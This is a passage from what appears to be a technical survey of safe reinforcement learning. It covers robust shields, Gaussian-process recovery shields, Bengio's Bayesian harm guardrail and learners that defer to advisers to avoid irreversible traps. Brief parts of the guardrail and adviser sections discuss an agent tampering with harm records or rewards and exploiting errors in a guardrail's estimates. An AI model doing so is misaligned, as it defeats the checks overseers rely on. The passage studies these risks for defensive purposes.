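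The other alternative, linearly updating intervals (LUI), was the default. It treats the initial range as if it summarised ten earlier trials and averages it with the new data. If the new data contradict the old range, that range counts for less. After 100 trials with ten slides, a range that started at almost 0 to 100% becomes 9.1% to 18.2%, much narrower than Hoeffding's. The worst-case risk of moving down from A is then 3.3%, so the shield already allows the move. But LUI has no statistical guarantee. If the true slide rate is 10%, the upper end of the LUI range falls below the true rate about 16% of the time after 1,000 trials and 38% of the time after 10,000. Hoeffding ranges avoid this error, but in the tests they sometimes stayed too wide to be useful.

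Robust shields did not always produce safer policies than optimistic ones. In the aircraft task, the learner had to avoid another plane that changed altitude at random. The learner soon found an imperfect route and flew it often, which narrowed the ranges there. Less familiar routes looked worse only because their ranges were wider, so the robust shield kept the learner on the first route. An optimistic shield let the learner look for safer alternatives. With the default settings, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit, and the shield mostly relied on its fallback rule.

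No single update schedule suited every task. The table gives the final policy's reward, followed by its probability of an unsafe episode:

| Task | Update every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94; 12.9% | 14.99; 10.5% | 14.89; 8.3% | 14.72; 7.0% |
| Ant and predator | −10.74; 9.7% | −10.46; 11.0% | 5.27; 4.5% | 6.06; 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71; 5.4% | 84.78; 4.1% | 57.05; 3.6% | 57.93; 3.6% |
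| Gravity | −2.32; 0.0% | 2.95; 1.9% | 8.27; 3.9% | 12.92; 8.2% |

In the ant task, frequent shield updates left the learner with a negative reward. One possible reason is that an early update is based on little data and commits the learner to a poor route. Before the first update, many actions look equally dangerous, so the fallback rule allows most of them and the learner explores more freely. Each update also changes which actions are available, and in several tasks reward fell temporarily while the learner adapted. In the gravity task, waiting longer to update the shield increased reward but also caused more crashes.

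The shield also has to look far enough ahead. In the crossroads task, which lasts 100 steps, the learner took the dangerous road when the lookahead was 75 steps or fewer. In the gravity task, extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced the probability of an unsafe episode from 47.1% to 1.5%, but reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

### A guarantee for every model in the ranges

The adaptive shield cannot guarantee that the total risk of an episode stays within the limit. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) provides this guarantee by extending the 2025 method in which the learner divides its risk budget among the possible next states. The average of the assigned budgets must now stay within the current budget for every set of probabilities in the ranges. In the proof, an imagined opponent picks the most harmful probabilities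 at each step.

In the two-room example, suppose the data show only that the robot enters the left room with a probability between 40% and 60%, and the limit on average damage is 0.5. If the robot knew this probability was exactly 50%, it could assign a budget of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right. With the uncertain data, those budgets could average 0.6 in the worst case, which exceeds the limit. The left room's budget can therefore be at most 0.83, since 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.5. If the harmful action earns 10 in the left room and 1 in the right, and the true entry probability is 50%, the robot earns an average of 4.2 instead of 5. Better data would narrow the range and recover the difference.

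The researchers prove that every policy that follows the shield stays within the risk limit for all models in the ranges, and that the learner never runs out of allowed choices. The proof requires only that the lowest worst-case risk at the start, or the upper bound the program uses for it, is within the limit.

They also prove a form of optimality. For any policy that is safe for all models in the ranges, the shield allows one that earns nearly as much, or just as much if the program calculates the worst-case risks exactly. This result requires bounded rewards and a starting risk strictly below the limit. If the shield works with a simplified version of the state, each history of simplified states and actions must also correspond to only one real history.

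Both results concern the learned model. The safety guarantee carries over to the real environment if the ranges contain the true probabilities, which held with 95% confidence in the experiments. That confidence applies to the data set as a whole, so if an unlucky sample produces a range that misses the true probability, the shield may exceed its risk limit in every later episode.

The guarantee about reward in the real environment is much looser. Leaving out errors in the calculated risks, it limits the loss to

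(2Z / (1 − γ)) · (γ^T + Tη / (κ + Tη))

for whichever number of steps T gives the smallest value. Z is the largest reward per step and γ the discount factor. Here η is the largest distance between the true transition probabilities and any in the ranges, and κ is the margin by which some policy stays below the risk limit even in the worst case. With Z = 1, γ = 0.99, κ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the bound is 159, when no two policies can differ by more than 200. Bringing it down to about 11 requires η = 0.00001. The formula does show that the loss disappears with unlimited data, but it says little about realistic amounts.

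Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid data starvation by collecting all the data beforehand. They use a simulator to test every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times. At 20,000 tests each, a 15-by-15 grid with five actions takes 22.5 million trials. In a real plant without a simulator, these trials would include all the dangerous actions the shield is supposed to prevent.

Their ranges come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact distribution of the counts and gives narrower ranges than Hoeffding's inequality for rare events. For ten slides in 100 trials, at the same error level as in the six-cell example, the range is 4.1% to 19.4%, compared with almost 0 to 25.5% from Hoeffding's inequality. The method can also work without a list of possible transitions if the engineers know the smallest probability any transition can have. Once the lower ends of the ranges for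 the observed outcomes add up to more than 1 minus that probability, the remaining probability is too small for an unseen outcome.

The tests covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and *Pac-Man*. The program needed to learn only the probabilities relevant to safety. In *Pac-Man*, it could ignore the coins, which alone have up to 2²⁸ possible arrangements, and work with 4,624 states. Robust shields met the required safety level in all the tests. With few samples, they reduced reward considerably, and in one version of *Pac-Man* the ranges were at first too wide for any shield to exist. With more samples, reward approached the level achieved with a shield based on the true model. Treating observed frequencies as exact often led to higher reward, but the resulting shield frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes.

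The safety levels in these tests ranged from 50% to 99%. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and each result is an average over three random seeds. These samples are large enough to reveal the simpler shield's failures but give only weak evidence for the 99% level, because certifying a harm rate below 1% takes 299 episodes without harm.

### A backup policy for continuous systems

A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a program can't count transitions for each state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead uses Gaussian processes, which SafeOpt also uses, to learn how the system moves. Engineers must supply a backup policy, a simple controller that steers the system towards a stable position. They must also supply an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves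 under the backup policy, whatever disturbances occur.

For a pole balanced on a cart, the invariant set might contain the states in which the pole is nearly upright and moving slowly. Staying inside this set is safe but restrictive, because the backup policy could also recover from a somewhat larger tilt. The shield therefore accepts a proposed push if the backup policy could still return the pole to this set afterwards.

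To check this, the program predicts the state after the push and after each of the next N steps under the backup policy. Each prediction is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with a probability of, say, 99.99%. The ellipsoids usually grow because uncertainty accumulates with each step. If they all lie within the safe region and the last one fits inside the invariant set, the learner may carry out the push. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

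If the system starts in the invariant set, the risk over an episode is at most the sum of the risks tolerated at each step. With 0.01% per step, an episode of 200 steps has a total risk of at most 2%. Calculating the ellipsoids directly is also faster than simulation, which would require about 46,000 runs without a failure for every decision to verify a risk of 0.01% with 99% confidence.

The proof assumes smooth dynamics, correct margins of error and normally distributed predictions. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the last assumption with 5,000 simulated states for each prediction step. It held well for the cart and pole, but in the basic obstacle-avoidance task 13 of 21 steps failed a normality test. With so many samples, the test detects even small deviations, and the researchers consider the fit broadly adequate. However, the shield relies on the outermost 0.01% of each distribution,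 where small deviations matter most.

The shield prevented violations in all ten simulated tasks once training was complete. Among the methods with no violations at that stage, it had the best or joint-best average reward in seven tasks, even though two competitors had access to the exact dynamics. Some violations occurred early in training, before the margins of error were reliable. The learner also starts by collecting random experience to build its first model. The safety guarantee therefore does not cover the start of training, when the learner has the least data.

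A weak backup policy can make the shield useless to the learner. In a task where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, the shield replaced the learner's action at every step. The robot stayed upright for the whole episode and earned the full survival bonus. A better backup policy or a larger invariant set might help, though such sets are hard to verify for complex robots.

### Trusting the most cautious plausible hypothesis

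Ranges for individual transitions describe uncertainty within one kind of model. Sometimes several competing explanations of how the world works imply different sets of dangerous actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail for this case in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, with powerful AI systems as the long-term application.

The program starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before seeing any data. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data. As Bengio explains in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, an action is safe if the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones and none of the plausible ones predicts serious harm from the action.

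Suppose three hypotheses remain for an action, listed in order of posterior probability:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm | Posterior as a share of the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 100% |
| B | 35% | 10% | 37% |
| C | 5% | 90% | 5% |

Averaging over the hypotheses gives a risk of 8.6%, so a program with a limit of 10% would allow the action. But if C is true, the action is almost certain to do harm.

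One of the two main theorems applies to independent observations from a fixed source. Its risk estimate comes from the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted chance of harm. In the table, this is C, with a product of 4.5%, so the estimated risk is C's predicted chance of harm, 90%. Once there are enough observations, the true risk is no higher than an estimate made this way, but the theorem doesn't specify how many are enough. It requires a finite or countable set of hypotheses that all make different predictions, and the true one must be among them with a prior above zero.

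A learner's observations are rarely independent, because its earlier results influence what it tries next. The second theorem therefore considers every hypothesis whose posterior is at least a threshold α times the running total, and its estimate is the highest risk that any of them predicts. With α = 0.5, only A is included and the estimate is 1%. With α = 0.1, B is also included and the estimate is 10%. With α = 0.04, all three are included and the estimate is 90%.

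If α is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds this estimate for any action. The proof uses the same betting argument as the sequential tests. The probability that the posterior of the true hypothesis ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. As long as the posterior stays above that level, the true hypothesis remains in the set, so the highest prediction in the set is at least the true risk.

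The condition on α can be very strict. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses and δ = 5%, α must be below 0.00005. The program then has to account for every hypothesis that the data have not almost completely ruled out.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has a visible list of ten features, and its average reward is the number of features it shares with a hidden list, which is one of 1,024 possible lists. If the reward in a round exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so arms with higher average rewards are more likely to cause an explosion. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 rounds each.

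With α near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, which prevented most explosions but yielded little reward. At intermediate values, it performed much like the simple average over hypotheses, sometimes a little better, sometimes worse. The guardrail from the first theorem was about as cautious as the one from the second theorem with a small α, although the first theorem's assumptions did not hold in this test.

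Even a guardrail with access to the hidden list allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10% per round. A 10% risk in each round gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion in 25 rounds. The theorems bound the risk of the next action, so someone still has to choose a limit that suits the length of the task.

In the experiment, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk far more often overall than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, guardrails with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

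Trying one arm here also provides evidence about the features of the others, so a blocked action need not remain unexplored. But nothing limits how cautious the guardrail can become, because a hypothesis can fit every observation and still predict harm from a harmless action that nobody has tried. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

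The data on harm can also be misleading. One hypothesis may predict when harm occurs and another when the system records harm. Their predictions match until the recording fails, and then the data favour the hypothesis about records, which is the wrong one. With a small enough α, both stay in the set until the first failure, so a system that counts tampering with the records as harm could at least try to avoid tampering for the first time.

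Calculating the posterior is easy for 1,024 hypotheses but infeasible for a realistic set, such as all computer programs that could explain the data. The researchers propose training a neural network to estimate it. Finding the hypotheses that pass the threshold is even harder. An agent might also learn to exploit errors in the estimates.

Bengio considers it much worse for the network to leave out a plausible hypothesis than to include a false one. Including a false hypothesis may make the guardrail reject a harmless action, but leaving out a plausible one can make it judge a dangerous action safe with high confidence. Sampling more hypotheses from the same network is unlikely to reveal the omission, because the network gives the missing hypothesis almost no probability. He suggests searching more widely for hypotheses and including every theory that people have written down, though this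 would still leave out any danger that no one has thought of.

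## Mistakes that cannot be undone, and asking an adviser

Sequential tests work only where the environment recovers after each harm, but some mistakes are permanent. A trap is a state from which good long-run results can no longer be reached, or the action that leads to that state. Trial and error alone cannot protect a learner from traps, because it reveals a trap only when the learner falls into it.

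### Two unmarked buttons

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example with two actions, which we can picture as a machine with two unmarked buttons. One button produces a unit of output each time the learner presses it. The other destroys the machine, so output stays at zero forever. A second machine looks the same, but its buttons are swapped.

Before the first press, the learner has no data, so it must choose the same way on both machines. If it presses the left button with probability p, it destroys one machine with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more. On that machine, expected regret for any algorithm is at least 500 units over 1,000 rounds and 500,000 over a million. A third button that does nothing would not help, because a learner that pressed only that button would lose a unit every round.

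Most theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assumption. Some results cover only ergodic environments, in which the learner can get from any state to any other, and others reset the learner after each episode. A third approach counts only the reward lost from the current state onwards. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a learner that has destroyed the machine succeeds by this measure, because no action could then earn more than zero. Burn-in inside a trusted set avoids traps only because engineers have already vouched for the first actions.

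### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove more broadly that an asymptotically optimal agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. They consider every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those with infinitely many states and no restarts. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in each of these environments, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current situation. This is a modest standard, since a trapped agent meets it by doing as well as possible inside the trap.

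The theorem assumes that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment and that the true environment satisfies the No Heaven assumption, which rules out near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, the agent's value (its expected discounted future reward, scaled to a maximum of 1) must stay below 1 by some margin in the long run, though occasional maximal rewards are allowed.

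Under these conditions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring where following some fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, becoming inaccessible means that such opportunities eventually stop. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot that could no longer cause its own destruction would have lost most of its abilities. They concede that the word would not suit a chess program.

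The main step of the proof shows that the agent must try every plan infinitely often. Suppose it tries a plan nine times and then never again, although the opportunity keeps coming back. A second environment could behave exactly like the true one until the tenth attempt, and then give maximal reward forever. The agent's experience fits both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second, a tenth attempt would raise its value to 1, but because the agent never makes that attempt, its value stays lower. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the first condition. The same argument works for any finite number of attempts.

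If a plan could destroy the agent, each attempt has at least some probability ε of doing so. With ε = 0.1%, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. Since the attempts never stop, its chance of surviving them all is zero. The theorem gives no timescale for this.

A weaker standard requires the agent to approach optimal reward only on average over time. Under this standard, destruction either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that opportunities for it no longer make up a lasting share of all time steps.

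The result depends mostly on the first condition, which requires the agent to give weight to the possibility of a world where the tenth attempt at something disastrous leads to permanently high reward. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never settle the question.

A Bayesian agent, which weighs possible environments by their probability, can leave such questions unanswered. In an example from the paper, a familiar action always gives a reward of ½. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it always gives 0. Trying it at the start has a value of 0.59, against 0.5 for the familiar action. After a failed attempt at step 100, the probability that it will ever give 1 has dropped to 1 in 103, and another attempt has a value of at most 0.46.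 The agent then has no reason to try again, though it may be missing a permanent improvement.

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to an adviser, whom they call a mentor. At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. When it does not defer, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so the total it can learn is limited, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor.

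The researchers tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that imposed a permanent penalty of 30 units per step. The mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor in 6.7% of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. However, nothing checks Mentee's own choices, so it could still enter a trap by misjudging an unfamiliar situation.

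### Acting only when every hypothesis allows it

Kosoy's method, delegative reinforcement learning, does check the learner's own actions. In each round, the learner either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the adviser picks the action, and the learner sees both the choice and the result. The adviser must meet two conditions in every state:

- The adviser never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run reward.
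- The adviser takes an optimal action with a probability above some number ε.

Kosoy calls such an adviser ε-sane. The adviser can still perform poorly, for example by choosing the best action in one round out of ten and wasting the other nine on harmless actions.

The learner starts with a finite list of N hypotheses. Each describes how the environment behaves and how the adviser chooses, and the adviser must be ε-sane under every one. Since a sane adviser never enters a trap, any action that the adviser might take in a state is safe there. The learner therefore approves an action if the adviser might take it under every hypothesis still on the list. The hypotheses can link evidence from one state to another, so the learner can approve an action without having seen the adviser take it in that state. Cohen and colleagues describe the algorithm as more restrictive than it is, with the learner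 taking an action only after seeing the adviser take it in the same state.

The algorithm has four parts:

1. At the start of each interval of T rounds, the learner draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to the current probabilities, and adopts an optimal policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the approved set contains that action. If not, it delegates.
3. After each round, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and drops any hypothesis whose probability is below a threshold η.
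4. If it drops the hypothesis it was following, it takes any approved action until the interval ends, and delegates when there is none.

Suppose the machine with two buttons has a third one that produces 0.2 units and does no harm. The learner knows this, but not which of the other two is fatal. The adviser presses the good button 10% of the time and the harmless third button otherwise. Whichever hypothesis the learner draws, the button it would then press is fatal under the other hypothesis, which implies that the adviser would never press that button. The learner therefore delegates to the adviser.

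When the adviser presses the harmless button, the learner gains no information, because that press is equally likely under both hypotheses. The adviser first presses the good button after ten rounds on average. That rules out one hypothesis, and the learner presses the good button from then on. It earns 1 unit per round, while the adviser averages 0.28.

### The price of caution

If the learner kept every hypothesis with any probability, a far-fetched one could make it delegate repeatedly. The threshold η prevents this, but the learner may then drop the true hypothesis and approve a fatal action. The probability of ever dropping the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), which bounds the false admission error.

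The proof also limits the number of delegations. The learner's initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is ln N. Each delegation removes an amount roughly proportional to ηε on average, so the expected number of delegations is at most about ln N / (ηε). With 100 hypotheses and ε = 10%, the exact version of the bound gives:

| Threshold η | Chance of ever dropping the true hypothesis | Average number of delegations |
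|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | up to 50% | up to 24,000 |
| 0.05% | up to 5% | up to 240,000 |
| 0.005% | up to 0.5% | up to 2.4 million |

The last column strictly applies to an idealised learner that never loses the true hypothesis.

The regret bound depends on the discount factor γ. Rewards more than about 1 / (1 − γ) rounds away count for little, so we call this number the horizon. With suitable choices of η and T, regret grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations as the horizon to the power 1/4. Ignoring constants, a horizon of 10,000 rounds gives a regret of 1,000 and 10 delegations. A horizon of 100 million rounds gives a regret of 1 million and 100 delegations, so the share of reward lost falls from 10% to 1%.

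However, the regret bound for the least favourable hypothesis contains a large factor, N^(3/2), which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. With that many hypotheses, and ignoring a constant that the theorem does not specify, the bound is smaller than the total available reward only for horizons of more than a trillion rounds. The learner must also set η and T in advance for a particular horizon.

### When all the advice comes first

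An earlier version of the method lets only the adviser see the rewards. The adviser must then choose the optimal action more often than any other (Kosoy, 2017, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*). With such an adviser, regret grows only like t^(2/3), where t is the horizon.

In a toy case, there are three actions and only one state that is not a trap. The learner knows the actions' three effects but not which action has which, so there are six possible environments. Out of t rounds, it delegates to the adviser for about the first t^(2/3), then repeats the adviser's most frequent choice for the rest. Ignoring constants, it delegates for 10,000 rounds out of a million, or 1 million out of a billion.

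The learner is in effect doing a burn-in, with an adviser in place of a trusted starting set. It does all its delegating at the start only because it has a single state to learn about. In a larger environment, it may reach an unfamiliar state late in the run and have to delegate again.

### Can anyone be such an adviser?

Readers on AI safety forums questioned whether an adviser could meet these conditions. One pointed out that the adviser would have to understand what the learner is doing. Suppose the learner is halfway through building a nuclear reactor when it delegates to an adviser who knows nothing about reactors. The adviser could easily do something disastrous, however sensible they are when working alone. This is a serious problem because the definition of an ε-sane adviser applies to every state, including those that only the learner's actions would bring about.

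The reply was that the adviser could keep a diary of their reasoning. The adviser would not start building a reactor without first writing an explanation of how it works. The learner takes only actions that the adviser might take, so it would also have to write the explanation first. The critic answered that this amounts to requiring transparency. The response was that the method itself would then produce transparency, without a separate technique. The exchange did not produce a formal analysis. An explanation also helps only if the adviser can tell whether it is correct.

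Kosoy concedes that the requirement is unrealistic for humans. The requirement also rules out using the learner to prevent catastrophes that the adviser could not avoid alone. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary, *New paper* (2019), a later variant with weaker conditions can handle such catastrophes.

The 2017 post relaxes the conditions for corrupt states, in which the adviser and the reward signal are no longer reliable. The adviser has to be sane only outside these states, but it must never cause the learner to enter one. There must also be a nearly optimal way to avoid them. MIRI adds that under these conditions the learner will never tamper with its own rewards or advice.

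Another objection was that an adviser who occasionally errs seems to cause linear regret. The earlier version of the method assumes an adviser who favours better actions but takes every action, including fatal ones, with some probability. If following this adviser leads into a trap with probability p, the expected loss is about p times the horizon.

The reply was that p depends on the horizon. The theorem considers a different adviser and learner for each horizon, and requires the adviser to be more reliable for longer horizons. If p shrinks like t^(−1/3), for example, the expected loss grows only like t^(2/3).

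That answers the mathematical objection but requires more of the adviser. A person does not become more careful in each round because the task is longer. If an adviser makes a fatal mistake once in 100,000 rounds, an opening phase of 10,000 delegated rounds has almost a 10% chance of ending in a trap. The 2019 theorem assumes that the adviser never enters a trap, though the variant for catastrophes allows a small probability of such mistakes.

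Michael Cohen raised a third objection in a comment on the 2017 post. One of the post's proofs assumes that the learner can reach every state from the starting state, and he concluded that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs. This doesn't appear to be right, because in an ergodic environment the learner can also get back, which the proof does not assume. For instance, a learner can reach the destroyed machine from the start but cannot return from it, and the 2019 paper uses this example to motivate the method. The theorem's actual restrictions are that the number of states is finite, the learner observes the state exactly, and the list of hypotheses includes the true one.

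### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Updating the probability of every hypothesis is practical only for simple problems. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the hypotheses with a measure of similarity between situations. In each round, the learner sees a situation described by n numbers and either acts or asks a mentor. Every action has some probability, which the learner never sees, of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chosen actions' probabilities over all rounds.

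Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. The goal is for both regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows.

The central assumption is local generalisation. If the learner is in situation x and copies what the mentor would do in situation x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most

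L · ‖x − x′‖

where L is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.02, copying the advice adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk. For example, a spot of 3 mm on an X-ray usually carries about the same cancer risk as one of 3.1 mm. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, the numbers describing the two spots would have to place them far apart.

Local generalisation is not enough on its own. The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky. Advice about one section gives no information about the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L = 1, and the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. On average, at least 900,000 rounds then fall in sections where it never asked, and it picks the risky action in about half of them. Each risky choice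 has an average risk of only 0.0025%, but 450,000 of them make catastrophe almost certain, whereas a mentor who knows the safe actions would never cause one.

The learner therefore also needs to know that the mentor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple class. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. Rules of the form "close the valve above a certain temperature" have a VC dimension of 1 if only the temperature is unknown. In the construction with sections, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit. A finite VC dimension is enough only if the situations are also not too concentrated in a small region. This condition is unnecessary if the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is finite.

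Under these conditions, an algorithm with two components achieves both goals. The first limits the number of mistakes by keeping a weighted list of candidate policies, consulting the mentor at random times, and lowering the weight of policies that gave the wrong answer. The second limits the harm from each mistake by checking each proposed action against earlier advice. If the mentor has never recommended that action in a similar situation, the learner consults the mentor before acting.

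When each situation can be described by one number, the extra risk of catastrophe over T rounds shrinks like T^(−1/3), and the number of questions to the adviser grows like T^(5/6). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million rounds would add a 1% risk of catastrophe and require 100,000 questions.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A learner can avoid catastrophe and still earn little reward. The 2024 paper left open whether a learner in an MDP with traps and no resets could also earn nearly as much reward as possible while asking for help less and less often. The 2025 paper shows that it can, measuring the learner's reward against the mentor's. The two start in the same state and each follows its own path, so a learner that enters a trap falls behind by everything the mentor goes on to earn.

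The proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. It starts with a standard algorithm that predicts the mentor's actions and sees the right answer every time. The table shows the approximate results for 100 million rounds and situations described by one number, without constants and logarithms:

| Step | Change to the algorithm | Result |
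|---|---|---|
| 1 | It sees the right answer only in randomly chosen rounds | 1 million questions, 100 mistakes |
| 2 | It also asks in unfamiliar situations | at most 0.01% risk per mistake, 1% in total |
| 3 | None | a loss of 1 million units, or 1% of the maximum reward |

The third step works because the learner never sees the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe. The bound from step 2 therefore holds for every set of probabilities that satisfies local generalisation, including one that measures the chance of reaching states the mentor would have reached. If the learner's mistakes change the probability of reaching any group of states by at most 1%, the learner loses at most about 1% of the total reward through those changes. It loses a little more by taking worse actions in the same states.

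Both regret and the number of questions grow like T to the power (2n + 1) / (2n + 2). This is always slower than T, but only slightly if n is large:

| Numbers describing a situation | Questions in 100 million rounds | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 1% |
| 3 | 10 million | 10% |
| 10 | 43 million | 43% |

The learner has to collect advice throughout the space of possible situations, which grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded data could reduce the number of questions considerably. They consider the algorithm unready for practical use because it needs exact distances between situations, full information about the state and a list of candidate policies that takes a lot of computation to produce.

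Unlike Kosoy's method, this one handles infinitely many states and needs no probabilities for hypotheses. But it guarantees only the mentor's level of reward, whereas Kosoy's learner can approach the optimum even with a mediocre adviser. The 2025 paper lists another difference, that Kosoy's regret bound grows linearly with the number of states, but Kosoy gives the bound in terms of the number of hypotheses.

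### Imitating a demonstrator where the models agree

A learner can also imitate a trusted demonstrator instead of learning from rewards. An imitator that behaves well on its training data may still fail in new situations, so one method keeps it learning while it works. The learner assigns a probability to each model of how the demonstrator behaves, and updates these probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it considers only the most probable models. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

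| | Left | Straight on | Right | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Model 2 | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Model 3 | 50% | 50% | 0% | |
| Learner | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

If the true model is among those considered, the probability that the learner takes an action on its own is never higher than the probability that the demonstrator would take it. The learner therefore never takes an action that the demonstrator never takes. If the demonstrator avoids traps, the learner does too, without needing to know where they are.

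Considering more models makes it more likely that the true one is included, but the learner then has to ask the adviser more often. Like the Bayesian harm bound of Bengio and colleagues, the method relies on the most cautious of several plausible models. The models' predictions converge as the learner gathers data, so the learner asks less often over time. But without a reward signal, it cannot discover that a better policy exists.

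### An expert who labels actions between episodes

The advisers described so far have to be available during the task. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022), an expert instead answers questions between episodes. The expert labels an action in a particular state as safe or unsafe, and the learner can ask only about states it has already seen.

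The method, SABRE, assumes that the engineers supply a class of possible safety rules that contains the true rule and has a finite VC dimension. It also assumes that they know one policy that is always safe, such as standing still.

Suppose a cleaning robot moves forward in steps of 5 cm near a staircase, and the engineers know that moving forward is safe only beyond some unknown distance from the edge. The expert has approved moving forward at 80 cm from the edge. The robot moves to 75 cm, where another step is safe under some possible values of the unknown distance but not others, so it stands still and asks the expert after the episode. If the expert approves the step, the robot can go on to 70 cm next time. At 30 cm, the expert labels the next step unsafe, and the robot has learned where the danger begins without taking an unsafe action.

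The region of disagreement is the set of states where rules that fit all the labels so far disagree about whether an action is safe. The learner approves a policy only if all these rules classify it as safe. A learner that simply pursued reward and fell back on the safe policy whenever it was unsure might rarely visit the states it needs to ask about. SABRE therefore gives its learner an artificial reward for reaching the region of disagreement, while allowing only approved policies.

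The reward lost through remaining uncertainty is at most H · U. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, each worth at most 1 unit of reward, and U is the highest probability, over all safe policies, of entering the region of disagreement during an episode. With 100 steps and U = 1%, the loss is at most 1 unit out of a possible 100.

Bennett and colleagues prove that, under their technical assumptions, SABRE takes no unsafe actions during training and finds a nearly optimal safe policy with high probability. The number of labels it needs grows more slowly than the number of trials.

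A yes-or-no label gives less information than a measurement. If the expert has approved a move at 80 cm and rejected it at 30 cm, the limit could be anywhere between those distances, judging by the labels alone. Numerical safety scores at the same two distances would narrow that range if the score changed linearly with distance, even with some noise.

The labels must also account for later danger. An expert who considers only the next step would approve the move down from A on the six-cell floor. The assumption that one policy is always safe excludes positions with no safe action, so the expert must reject any action that could lead to such a position.

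## When a restricted action set speeds learning and when it slows it

Restricting a learner to approved actions affects how many trials it needs, as well as how much harm it does. Removing bad actions leaves fewer to try and prevents failures that would end episodes early. A learner that picks a crash-causing action in 10% of steps gets through 50 steps in only 0.5% of its episodes, so it rarely sees the later part of a task. But some unsafe actions are informative, and a learner that can't take them has to gather the same information more slowly. If the approved set leaves out the best action, the learner can never earn the full reward.

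### A robot that already knows where the walls are

Castellano and colleagues measured the speed-up with a simulated robot in a 5-by-5 room with an obstacle in the middle. The robot drives at a constant speed and picks a new heading every half second. It first learned the barrier, a table of actions after which it might be unable to avoid damage. It then used Q-learning to learn a route from one corner of the room to a goal near another, choosing only among actions the barrier allowed. The robot gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for a collision, and lost points equal to its distance from the goal at every step.

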